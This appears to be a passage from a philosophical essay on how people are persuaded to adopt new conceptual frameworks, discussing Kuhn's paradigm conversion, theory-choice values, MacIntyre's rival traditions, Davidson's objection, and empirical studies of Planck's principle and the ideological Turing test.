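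### False frameworks can look attractive too

The main objection to this approach is that people who are wrong can use comparisons too. Suppose a courtier hears about Moore's ruins and tells the king to think of a theatre, where the furniture on stage may look a hundred years old though the carpenters finished it last week. The ruins, he says, are scenery of the same kind. The comparison is vivid and easy to follow, and it makes a false doctrine more attractive.

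Wittgenstein worried about such comparisons. In *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge 1939*, he traced certain misunderstandings to a tendency to treat expressions with very different functions as alike. One of his examples was the word "number", which people apply to all sorts of cases because of an analogy. Godden and Brenner rely on analogies to defend irrational numbers, but they also think that analogies have misled philosophers. They mention the comparison of knowledge to a building, which makes people look for a foundation that supports itself.

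Even an orderly series can mislead. Any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so the series 3⁰, 2⁰, 1⁰ suggests that 0⁰ is 1. But zero to any positive power is 0, so the series 0³, 0², 0¹ suggests that 0⁰ is 0. Each series is as tidy as the one Wisdom's tutor wrote, but the two answers can't both be right. Someone who saw only one series would probably find it convincing.

A persuader can also mislead by choosing which cases to show. Godden and Brenner recall that many people once believed everything pointed to classical mechanics as the universal explanation. Wittgenstein replied that only the things scientists were concentrating on pointed that way. The impression was wrong even though every case those people had in mind may have been genuine.

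### Telling good showing from bad

By Godden and Brenner's own standard, a person who accepts a new concept comes to see that it suits his projects and "allows one to go on". The boy can go on to do more arithmetic with 3 × 0 = 0, but the king can also go on ruling with the courtier's theatre in mind, perhaps more comfortably than before. The standard is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which projects matter.

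*On the Pragmatics of Deep Disagreement*, which builds on Godden and Brenner's view, makes the standard more precise. It argues that someone who defends a way of understanding a concept is partly making a stipulation, which is supposed to serve ends that the speaker and the audience share. The audience can therefore object that the stipulation doesn't serve those ends, or that they don't share the ends. In one example, two legal theorists disagree about whether a chimpanzee is a person, and each points out a consequence of the other's definition that the other can examine. Peter says that anything that can feel pain and think to some degree is a person. Linda objects that people would then have to provide wild chimpanzees with healthcare, which she finds absurd. Peter replies that her definition, which requires sophisticated reflection, excludes some severely disabled human beings.

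People can reason about drawbacks like these, but Linda accepts hers, and the two theorists still disagree. Shared goals can also give people a reason to accept a falsehood. If the king and his courtiers all want an obedient kingdom, the doctrine that the world began with him may serve that goal very well.

The examples suggest some further marks of good showing. An honest persuader lets people look for differences as well as likenesses, and doesn't hide cases that count against his view. He lets them try a rival comparison, as the boy could set "doing nothing to 3" beside the tutor's series. The new concept should also help with a problem they already had, rather than one he has just given them. The courtier is hiding contrary cases if he keeps the king away from the ruins. A sincere courtier who lets the king explore freely may meet all these conditions and still be wrong.

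Godden and Brenner have no test that would rule him out, and they don't think they need one. They draw on the philosopher Ben Tilghman, who points out that people have no strict procedure for judging whether someone's love is genuine. Some people still judge better than others, and a strict procedure would turn this kind of judging into something else. Godden and Brenner say much the same about judging philosophical persuasion. They are right that good judgment doesn't always need a rule. But a person whose framework has trained his judgment badly will use that judgment to assess the comparison he is offered, and he may not notice what is wrong with it.

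How serious this is depends on what people can check afterwards. The boy can work out what his answer would do to the rest of arithmetic. Moore can ask the king to predict how many rings an old beam in the ruins will have, and the king can't get any particular number from the courtier's theory. A convert has much less to go on to judge whether the preacher's message has rescued him, because he may have learned from the preacher what it means to need rescue.

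## Kuhn on conversion to a new paradigm and the charge of irrationality

Scientists can check their theories against observation, but Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that no proof can force them to give up one fundamental theory for another. He described those who change theories as converts.

Kuhn called the shared framework of a scientific community its "paradigm". It includes theories, methods, instruments and standards. In a narrower sense, the word refers to the solved problems that students learn from. Scientists spend most of their time on what Kuhn called normal science, using their paradigm to solve puzzles without testing it. They start to question it only when they have long failed to solve an important puzzle, and even then they judge it by comparing it with a rival.

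### Why Kuhn spoke of conversion

Scientists could choose between two paradigms by counting the problems each had solved if they all worked on the same problems by the same standards. Kuhn wrote that these conditions "are never met completely", as Patton quotes him in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, a close reading of Kuhn's chapter on how revolutions end. Kuhn called the lack of a common measure "incommensurability" and thought it had several sources.

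Supporters of rival paradigms disagree about problems and standards. The French chemist Proust held that a compound always contains its elements in fixed proportions, while his opponent Berthollet thought the proportions could vary. If Berthollet produced a substance with varying proportions, Proust could say that it was a mixture and not a compound. Rivals also use the same words differently. Some people understood space to be flat by definition, so they laughed at Einstein's claim that it is curved. Kuhn also thought that rivals see different things when they look in the same direction. One group saw a weight on a string falling with difficulty, while another saw a pendulum repeating its motion.

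A new paradigm may also do no better than the old one at first, or do worse in some areas. Kuhn pointed out in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. The oxygen theory of burning explained changes in weight that the older theory, in which burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, had hardly addressed. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Philosophers now call this kind of loss of explanatory power "Kuhn-loss".

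Kuhn concluded that scientists can't move between paradigms one step at a time. In a passage that *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) quotes, he compared the change to a gestalt switch, such as the moment when a drawing of a duck starts to look like a rabbit. He wrote that the change must happen all at once or not at all, "though not necessarily in an instant".

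The duck-rabbit comparison is misleading in some ways. Someone who has seen both animals can usually switch between them, and can also look at the lines on the page without seeing either. Kuhn noted that scientists aren't free to switch back and forth like this. They also have no neutral equivalent of those lines to return to, since each side describes the evidence partly in its own terms. Most importantly for the question of rationality, an astronomer can find out more about whether the earth moves, but nobody could find out whether the drawing is a duck or a rabbit by looking harder, because it is no more one than the other.

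### The charge that Kuhn made science irrational

Several philosophers thought Kuhn had left scientists with no good reasons for changing their minds. Imre Lakatos said Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter of "mob psychology". Dudley Shapere took Kuhn to mean that a group's decision to adopt a paradigm "cannot be based on good reasons of any kind, factual or otherwise". Israel Scheffler said that, on Kuhn's view, debates between paradigms would have to be "mere persuasive displays without deliberative substance". Kuhn quoted all three charges in his 1977 essay and said they showed total misunderstanding.

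Scheffler defended the objectivity of science, which he thought required scientists to be able to deliberate about rival theories and assess them critically. He took Kuhn's main thesis to be that they generally can't do this when a paradigm changes. But other parts of Kuhn's book seemed to him to allow it, which made Kuhn's position look inconsistent.

Kuhn's text gave his critics some support. In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, McMullin quotes Kuhn's claim that each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence. Such an argument can show what science would be like for someone who adopted the paradigm, but it can't compel anyone who refuses to "step into the circle". This is close to Lynch's condition that each side in a deep disagreement can justify its principle only by arguing in a circle. Kuhn also wrote that a historian will never find a point at which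 resistance to a new theory becomes illogical or unscientific.

### Kuhn's reply: shared values without a rule

Kuhn answered in a Postscript that he wrote in 1969 for the second edition of *Structure*. He said that scientists can't settle a choice of theory by anything like a mathematical proof, but that this doesn't mean they have no good reasons. Their reasons work as values, which people can share and still apply differently. In the 1977 essay, Kuhn listed five:

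- **Accuracy:** the theory's consequences agree with experiments and observations in its field.
- **Consistency:** the theory doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories on related subjects.
- **Scope:** its consequences extend well beyond the facts it was designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to new relationships among known ones.

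Scientists can disagree about what one of these values requires. Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two, so in that sense Copernicus's system was simpler. But astronomers needed to calculate where planets would be on particular dates, which took about as much work with either system.

The values can also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted physics of the time used a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. An astronomer therefore had good reason to reject Copernicus if he cared most about agreement with physics, and to accept him if he cared most about simplicity in the first sense.

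People can share values and agree about the facts but make opposite choices. In an invented example, Anna and Ben are choosing between an established theory, Old, and a rival, New. They agree on how each theory scores out of 10 on three values, but they divide ten points of weight differently among those values.

| Value | Old | New | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
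| Consistency | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fruitfulness | 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Anna multiplies each score by the weight she gives that value and adds the results. Old gets 40 + 27 + 6 = 73, and New gets 30 + 12 + 18 = 60, so she chooses Old. With Ben's weights, Old gets 24 + 18 + 15 = 57 and New gets 18 + 8 + 45 = 71, so he chooses New. Neither has miscalculated, ignored a value, or resorted to threats or flattery.

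Now suppose further research raises New's scores for accuracy and consistency to 9. Anna's total for New rises to 45 + 27 + 18 = 90, and she changes her mind without changing her weights. New is now at least as good as Old on every value and better on two, so nobody who gives any weight to accuracy or fruitfulness can consistently prefer Old. A community can therefore come to agree even if its members never agree on how to rank their values. This fits Kuhn's claim in the Postscript that good reasons are "ultimately decisive for the group".

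The example also suggests that Kuhn went too far in saying that resistance never becomes illogical. If Anna accepted the new scores and still chose Old, she would contradict her own values. She could avoid this by disputing the scores, since the values are imprecise, but she couldn't do so forever without making excuses. Kuhn allowed for something like this when he said that Joseph Priestley, the English chemist who defended phlogiston, was unreasonable to resist for as long as he did.

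Kuhn thought such differences useful. He argued that nobody would have improved Copernicus's system if nobody had found reasons to prefer it while it was still no more accurate than Ptolemy's. This is a good argument for having some scientists work on a new theory, but a weaker one for believing the theory. Ben may be right to spend ten years developing New because it looks fruitful, even if Old is still more likely to be true.

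The table also makes the choice look easier than it usually is, because it puts accuracy and fruitfulness on the same scale. Suppose scientists can only rank three theories, A, B and C, on each value. Accuracy ranks them A, B, C; simplicity ranks them B, C, A; and scope ranks them C, A, B. A ranks above B on two of the three values, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so counting values produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining such rankings satisfies all of a short list of plausible conditions.

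The philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to Kuhn's values. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains that his result would mean the values can't determine a choice at all. Kuhn had said only that they don't fully determine it. The paper defends Kuhn by using the subjective elements he allowed in theory choice. Scientists can also often do more than rank theories. For example, they can say that one theory is far more accurate than another and only slightly less simple. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if they can compare such differences across values.

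### Whether the values are good ones

Even if all scientists share these values, they might share bad ones, as the king and his courtiers could. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey objects that Kuhn doesn't ground his values in anything that makes them a guide to the truth, and so gives science only a minimal kind of objectivity. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely and that two people with opposed criteria could both be right.

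The objection matters most when the dispute is between science and something else. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* interprets Kuhn as saying that a choice is rational if it follows the values characteristic of an activity. This explains how a chemist can choose rationally between two theories of burning. But following an oracle is also an activity with its own values, so on this definition both the people who follow it and a physicist may be rational, and neither has a reason to join the other.

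McMullin tries to supply the missing justification. He distinguishes the goals of science, accurate prediction and explanation, from the values that help people reach them. He argues that scientists can justify these values by looking at how well theories with a certain feature have done in the past, or by working out why such theories should be expected to do well. Kuhn had doubted that experience could justify the values, because he thought this would amount to solving the problem of induction, the puzzle of how the past can be a guide to the future. McMullin replies that scientists need only the ordinary support that comes from learning by experience.

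This also helps with the oracle, at least in part. If its followers want to know whether it will rain, they share the physicist's goal of prediction. The physicist would have less to offer people who consult the oracle to honour a god.

McMullin's main historical example is Copernicus. In *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), Kuhn had written that the new astronomy's real appeal was aesthetic, and that the first astronomers to choose it could only follow their taste. McMullin disagrees, because Copernicus's system explains why Venus and Mercury never appear far from the sun. Ptolemy had each of them move on a small circle whose centre travelled around the earth on a larger one, and he had to stipulate that this centre always stayed in line with the sun. In Copernicus's system, the two planets orbit closer to the sun than the earth does, so they must always appear near it.

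Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest when they are opposite the sun in the sky. Copernicus could explain this too, because the earth is then between them and the sun, and so closest to them. McMullin argues that Ptolemy's system could predict these patterns but not explain them. A theory that explains what its rival stipulates is more likely to be true, not just more elegant.

This is a good answer to the question, which Wittgenstein left open, of why a view's simplicity or symmetry should count in its favour. By the same reasoning, Moore's account of the tree rings and ruins is more likely to be true than the king's, and not just simpler. But such an argument may support less than its author hopes. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe later proposed that the planets go round the sun while the sun goes round a stationary earth, and his system explains the same facts about Venus and Mars. Copernicus's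 argument gave a reason to put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions, but not, by itself, a reason to think that the earth moves.

McMullin thinks Kuhn's real challenge was to the truth of scientific theories, not the rationality of scientists. Kuhn held that later theories solve more puzzles than earlier ones, but he saw no reason to think they come closer to describing what exists. On this view, an astronomer could have good reasons to use Copernicus's system but no reason to believe it was true. That is awkward for an account of conversion, since the converts Kuhn described had changed their beliefs about the world as well as their tools.

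### Changing a framework piece by piece

In *Structure*, Kuhn said that standards usually shift when paradigms change. By 1977 he was calling accuracy, scope and fruitfulness "permanent attributes of science", provided people define them loosely. The later view may not fit every case, but it makes it much easier to see how scientists can change paradigms rationally, because they keep the same values.

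McMullin shows that Kuhn's revolutions vary greatly in depth. The discovery of X-rays upset laboratory procedures but left physical theory and its standards almost untouched. The oxygen theory transformed chemistry, but Priestley and his opponent Lavoisier seem to have judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, though they may have weighted them differently. In the century and a half between Copernicus and Newton, scientists also changed their minds about what counts as evidence. Galileo relied on measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that followers of Aristotle thought illegitimate.

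The charge of irrationality is therefore most serious for this last change. McMullin suggests that even here the two sides shared enough to argue. Galileo first tried to undermine Aristotle's physics on its own terms, then offered an alternative whose advantages an Aristotelian might come to admit. People who accepted his physics for those reasons could then accept his methods, because the methods had produced it.

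The American philosopher Larry Laudan gave a general account of this kind of gradual change in *Science and Values* (1984). He argued that scientists can change a paradigm one part at a time rather than all at once. They can change a theory while keeping their methods, and later change a method because their best theories show that it works badly, or give up an aim because they find they can't achieve it. At each step, they use the parts they haven't changed to judge the part they are changing. Two communities could end up very far apart in this way, even though everyone could give reasons for each change they made.

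As McMullin notes, Laudan had criticised Kuhn for making science too subjective, yet Kuhn ended up with the more rigid view of scientific values. Laudan and Shapere held that these values change over time, for reasons. McMullin worries that their account sets no limit on how far the values might change, but this isn't a strong objection if each change was an improvement by standards that people had good reason to hold. A harder problem for Laudan is that someone brought up in the new science may face someone brought up in the old one, and the two may not have time to repeat a century of small steps. Laudan's account shows that there is a reasonable route from the old science to the new, but it doesn't show that every convert took that route.

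Patton gives more weight to what Kuhn said about seeing. On her reading, scientists don't simply confirm or refute a paradigm with evidence, because a paradigm is partly a way of approaching the evidence. A persuader has to get sceptics to think of things, and even see them, differently. She imagines someone trying to persuade the people who laughed at curved space. The persuader could ask them to set aside their usual meaning of "space", suppose that matter affects its curvature, and consider whether this would give them a simpler account of gravity and solve problems that Newton's theory handles badly.

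This resembles the way Wisdom's tutor used a series of sums, and it seems realistic about how people come to take a strange idea seriously. But the persuader's last suggestion appeals to simplicity and problem-solving, which Newton's supporters valued too. Astronomers could also compare what the two theories predicted for the orbit of Mercury. Patton is right that evidence alone may not persuade someone who can't make sense of the new theory, but it can help a good deal to persuade them once they understand it.

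Patton also reports that Kuhn later greatly narrowed his claim of incommensurability. By 1982 Kuhn was saying that only a handful of terms resist translation after a paradigm changes, and he insisted that people can compare theories that lack a common measure. He still distinguished translating a theory from adopting it, and the Postscript kept the word "conversion". He wrote there that good reasons give people motives for converting and make conversion more likely, but are not the conversion itself. This allows for rational conversion, in which someone adopts the new way of thinking partly because of good reasons for it, but also for people who accept those reasons and still can't convert.

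### Whether opponents die out instead of converting

Kuhn observed that scientists often never convert to a new paradigm. Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death, and Newton's work took more than half a century to win general acceptance, particularly on the Continent. Kuhn also quoted the German physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it, rather than because the opponents are convinced. If Planck was right, a scientific community can adopt a new framework even when few of its existing members convert.

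Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by comparing British scientists' ages with how soon they accepted that species evolve after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among the great majority, who accepted evolution by 1869, age in 1859 had no relation to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older. The medical humanities journal Hektoen International gives the number of scientists as 78 and reports that age had no influence, which is true within the majority but omits the age difference between them and the holdouts.

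The study counts against a literal reading of Planck, since many established scientists changed their minds within ten years, but it doesn't show why they did. A young naturalist might have accepted Darwin's theory early because it was fashionable, and an older one might have resisted because he knew of facts it didn't yet explain. Hektoen International also mentions a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, so the effect of age doesn't always run in the same direction.

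Age may affect what scientists work on more than what they believe. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine is normally the head of the laboratory. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) suggests that resistance often comes from established scientists' position and influence, not just their age.

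In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied that influence by looking at what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, using an algorithm that compares articles by topic and ignores citations and co-authorship. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, matching them by the scientist's age and by features of the article that defined each subfield, such as its journal, year and number of citations.

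The researchers then compared how publication changed in the two groups after the death. This design removes any trend that affected both groups equally, such as the general growth of science. Compared with the control subfields, papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

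The increase was greatest among the most influential papers. The number of papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by an estimated 38 per cent or so, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise at all. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on work from outside the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep them out. They think outsiders were just reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

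These results support part of Planck's claim, because a prominent scientist's death can open a field to new ideas. They don't show that opponents of a new paradigm refuse to convert. Azoulay and colleagues studied ordinary research within a settled framework, and they note that tests of whether established scientists accept new paradigms more slowly have found little support for the idea. They also counted papers and grants rather than beliefs, so the newcomers may have held the same views for years while writing about something else. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, which suggests that they moved work from one subfield to another. An outsider who waits until a famous rival has died may be making a sensible career decision, and the timing doesn't show which of them had better reasons for their ideas.

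## The view that one must learn the rival framework from inside

A follower of Aristotle who heard that a rolling ball needs nothing to keep it moving could understand every word and still find the claim absurd. According to the fourth view, he can't judge the new physics fairly until he has learned to think in it, much as people learn a language by living among its speakers.

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed this view in the essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977) and the book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He worked in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. But as Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, MacIntyre's account of how traditions compete is distinct from his commitment to that one, so people can accept the account without sharing his philosophy.

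### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre's essay begins with crises in ordinary life. A man who believes his employers value him is suddenly fired and has to work out what he misunderstood. Hamlet comes home to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle, and he doesn't know which account of events at court to believe. MacIntyre thinks people resolve such a crisis by finding a new account that explains both why their old beliefs seemed reasonable and how they were misled by them.

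He says much the same about traditions, by which he means long-running arguments among people who share some basic beliefs and standards. MacIntyre denied that rival traditions are completely incommensurable. In the book, he describes how someone could compare two of them:

1. She learns the rival tradition as a "second first language". She picks it up as a child would, by taking part in a community's life, rather than by matching its words to words she already knows.
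2. She looks for problems that one of the traditions has failed to solve, judging by that tradition's own standards.
3. She asks whether the other tradition can solve those problems and also explain why the first one couldn't.

If it can do both, people in the failing tradition have a reason to change sides that they can recognise by standards they already hold. They need to learn the rival's language first because the solution may use concepts that their own tradition lacks.

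MacIntyre's main scientific example is Galileo's relation to late medieval physics, and the problem of thrown objects shows how the steps work. Aristotle taught that a spear in flight needs something to keep pushing it, and suggested that the air does this. In the fourteenth century, Jean Buridan, a philosopher in Paris who worked within Aristotle's tradition, objected that a heavy wheel keeps spinning even though no air can get behind it. He proposed that the thrower gives the spear an "impetus" that carries it along. But his successors disagreed about what impetus was and whether it faded by itself, and they couldn't calculate the spear's path from it. They were failing at their own goal of explaining motion by its causes.

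Galileo gave up the assumption that had caused the trouble. He held that a ball on a smooth, level surface keeps its speed unless something slows it down, so only changes in its motion need a cause. Scholars at Merton College, Oxford, had proved in the fourteenth century that a body speeding up steadily from rest covers the same distance as one moving at half its final speed for the same time. Galileo applied this theorem to falling bodies. If a stone gains speed *a* every second, its speed after *t* seconds is *at*, and it has fallen ½ × *at* × *t*, or ½*at*². The distances it falls in successive seconds are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. Galileo could then work out the curved path of a thrown object by combining this fall with a steady forward motion.

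Galileo could also explain why Aristotle's followers had gone wrong. Friction and air resistance slow almost everything that moves on earth, so anyone who sees a cart stop when the horse stops will naturally think that motion needs a constant push. MacIntyre argued that Galileo's achievement let people tell the history of late medieval physics as a coherent story, showing what each earlier thinker had got right and where he had failed.

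MacIntyre goes further than McMullin, who points out that Galileo first attacked Aristotle's physics on its own terms. MacIntyre also asks the winning side to explain the loser's mistake. That demand alone is easy to meet. Paul could say that sin had blinded Saul, and a creationist can say the same of a geologist. Galileo's explanation was better because other people could test it. If friction stops a rolling ball, the ball should roll further on a smoother surface, and it does.

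MacIntyre's method also can settle a dispute only when one tradition is in trouble by its own standards. The king who thinks the world began with him never tried to predict how many rings an old beam would have, so he needn't regard his lack of a prediction as a failure. A tradition that wins has only been shown to be better than the rivals it has met so far. MacIntyre accepted this because he thought any tradition might face a crisis later.

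### Translating a theory and thinking in it

Kuhn drew a similar distinction in his Postscript to *Structure*. He wrote that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution can learn to translate each other's claims, and may find good reasons for a rival theory by doing so. But a person who translates a theory into his own terms has not made it his own until he finds himself thinking and working in it.

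Kuhn held that nobody can come to think in a new framework just by deciding to. Some people slip into it while they are learning to translate it. Others never do, and he gave the example of scientists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age. Such a scientist may be fully persuaded that the new theory is better without being converted to it. Kuhn wrote that a scientist in this position can use the theory, but only "as a foreigner in a foreign environment", relying on the work of colleagues who think in it naturally.

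Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes what the native speakers have learned. Students of Newton's physics learn the word "force" from a range of cases their teachers show them, such as a stretched spring or a pushing arm, and from laws that use the word, rather than from a definition. They also have to unlearn some older examples. For children and followers of Aristotle, a thrown stone moves by force, while a falling stone or a spinning top doesn't. For a Newtonian, forces act in all three cases, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed is force-free. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to help students see this.

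These examples show why someone might need inside knowledge to do physics well, but not that he needs it to judge physics well. The middle-aged scientist has seen the same experimental results as his younger colleagues, so he may have equally good grounds for believing quantum mechanics. His colleagues will probably be quicker to see what to try next, but feeling at home in a theory is not further evidence for it. Kuhn's distinction therefore counts against the strict version of the fourth view, because the persuaded scientist has chosen the new theory for good reasons while still an outsider.

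### Davidson's objection

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could be unable to understand a framework in the way the comparison with foreign languages suggests. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he treated a framework as a language and asked whether a language could exist that nobody could translate into ours.

Suppose explorers meet people who make complicated sounds. To have a rival framework, these people must have beliefs, many of them true. But the explorers can learn what those beliefs are only by matching the people's sentences with circumstances, for example by noticing that they say a certain sentence when it rains. If this failed for every sentence, the explorers would have no reason to think the sounds were a language. Davidson added that we can't make sense of sentences that are true but untranslatable, because we understand what it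 is for a foreign sentence to be true by saying in our own words what would make it true.

Davidson thought that partial failures of translation raise a different problem. Suppose the explorers have worked out most of the language, and the people then seem to say that whales are fish. They may have a false belief about whales, or their word may cover more animals than "fish" does. An interpreter has to assume that they are right about most things in order to translate them at all, and she can then choose whichever reading makes better sense of the rest of what they say. He concluded that she could never clearly show that they had different concepts rather than different opinions.

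Kuhn conceded part of this. Patton (2015), in *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories*, quotes his remark that describing incommensurability as a failure of translation is "literally correct but regularly overinterpreted". Kuhn meant that no language can express both theories without some loss. People can still compare them, just as they can see that a circle's circumference is longer than six of its radii and shorter than seven, although no fraction of the radius measures it exactly.

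Kuhn's main answer to Davidson was that learning a language is different from translating it. He agreed that a speaker of one language can, with enough effort and imagination, understand anything said in another. But the speaker does this by learning the other language, and may still be unable to translate one into the other. Davidson's explorers could therefore discover that the sounds were a language by learning to speak it, even if parts of it had no English equivalent.

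Kuhn could explain in English that Aristotle's word for motion covers every change with two end points, including an acorn's growth into an oak. But he argued that English speakers who add such words to their language have to keep them apart from the rest. In *The Road Since Structure*, he imagined people who meet an animal that is both a dog and a cat. Their language treats dogs and cats as separate kinds, so they can't just add a name for the animal and have to reorganise the kinds themselves. In the same way, a physicist can report that Aristotle's followers saw no force in a falling stone, but she can't use their word for force alongside Newton's laws, because it applies to different cases.

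Davidson's argument works well against the idea of a framework wholly closed to outsiders, but neither Kuhn nor MacIntyre needed that idea. Kuhn's reply works for small groups of connected words such as "force" and "mass", but it doesn't show that every serious disagreement involves such words. Patton defends Kuhn's claim for changes of paradigm but thinks it is unjustified as a general claim about how people use language in different settings. Leave and Remain voters in Britain's EU referendum, for example, have little trouble understanding each other's sentences.

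### Caplan's ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test whether someone has learned a rival framework (Econlib, 2011). He was answering the economist Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan called his proposal an "ideological Turing test", after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human being.

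In Caplan's version, he would join five liberal social scientists in an online chat room and pretend to be a liberal. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Random guessing would identify the impostor one time in six, so a pretender does well if the judges do little better than that. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

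The choice of judges matters, because a liberal's idea of a conservative may convince other liberals but no conservatives. The judges also mustn't know who is pretending. The legal scholar Ilya Somin wrote liberal arguments on his blog soon after Caplan's proposal, and most of the readers who responded thought he had failed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) points out that those readers already knew he was a libertarian.

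### What happened when researchers ran the test

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned the idea into a measure of open-mindedness. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 on each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side judged each reason.

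The researchers set two standards for passing. Under the absolute standard, a real holder of the view had to agree or strongly agree with the imitation. Under the relative standard, the imitation's rating had to at least match the average rating, rounded to the nearest point, that holders of the view gave their own side's reasons.

| Writer's real position | Position imitated | Passed absolute standard | Passed relative standard |
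|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Non-vegan | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegan | Vegan | 71% | 71% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | For them | 54% | 54% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | Against them | 49% | 54% |
| Leave | Remain | 46% | 64% |
| Remain | Leave | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' two scores differ so much because non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons, rating them 4.49 on average. That rounds to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation passed the relative standard even if a non-vegan was indifferent to it. Brand and colleagues see good mutual understanding in these results, but acknowledge that the number of failed reasons could also be surprising.

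People who passed tended to think better of their opponents. In the veganism group, an estimated 44 per cent of those who failed the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 70 per cent of those who passed. Under the relative standard, the figures were 56 and 58 per cent. People who said they often read about the issue or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass, and among those writing about veganism they did worse on the absolute standard. One would expect reading and discussion to help if the test measured depth of understanding, even though they are not the kind of immersion MacIntyre had in mind.

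Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a study that comes closer to Caplan's idea than Brand and colleagues' work, because its raters tried to spot impostors. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, in Experimental History, describes how they asked 902 Americans in 2019 to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. A random half had to argue for the party they opposed, and writers could earn a bonus by convincing most of their readers. Another 746 people each read 16 of these statements and guessed which were real.

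The readers did no better than chance at telling genuine statements from fakes, even among statements presented as coming from their own party. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. A statistical model got about 70 per cent right, so the fakes differed from the genuine statements in ways that readers missed. Mastroianni and his colleagues mention that when Mike Yeomans asked people to argue for and against Obamacare, the American health insurance law, his participants imitated their opponents badly. Success may therefore depend on the issue or the task.

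### What passing doesn't show

Both studies asked for much less than Caplan did, because nobody could question the writers. Most Americans know that Republicans tend to favour lower taxes and can write 100 words about it without understanding why anyone would care. One of Caplan's readers objected under his original post that people can parrot an argument without understanding its premises. Follow-up questions would help, since a pretender would have to apply the view to cases he hadn't prepared for.

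Brand and colleagues also edited the reasons before anyone rated them. One writer had described vaccine sceptics as "idiots" who think they will become magnetic. The researchers removed the insult and put the sentence in the first person, so the raters saw a sincere statement of this fear. This was a sensible way to test whether writers knew which reasons their opponents give, but it hid evidence that some writers found those reasons ridiculous. Brand and colleagues say that their test can't reveal what a mimic believes, and that they wanted reasons opponents would give, whether or not those reasons were good.

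Failing the test doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. Another of Caplan's readers said he had been a socialist before becoming a libertarian. He could still state the socialist arguments, but he thought he would have trouble making them persuasive because he no longer believed them. He might do worse on the test than someone who understands socialism less but imitates socialists well.

### Whether understanding draws people in

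Caplan suggested that if nearly everyone who can explain a position correctly comes to agree with it, the position is more likely to be true. His example was free trade. Such agreement is some evidence, but people who already find free trade attractive may be more likely to study economics, and their teachers may reward them for agreeing. A monastery could also produce many people who understand and accept its doctrine.

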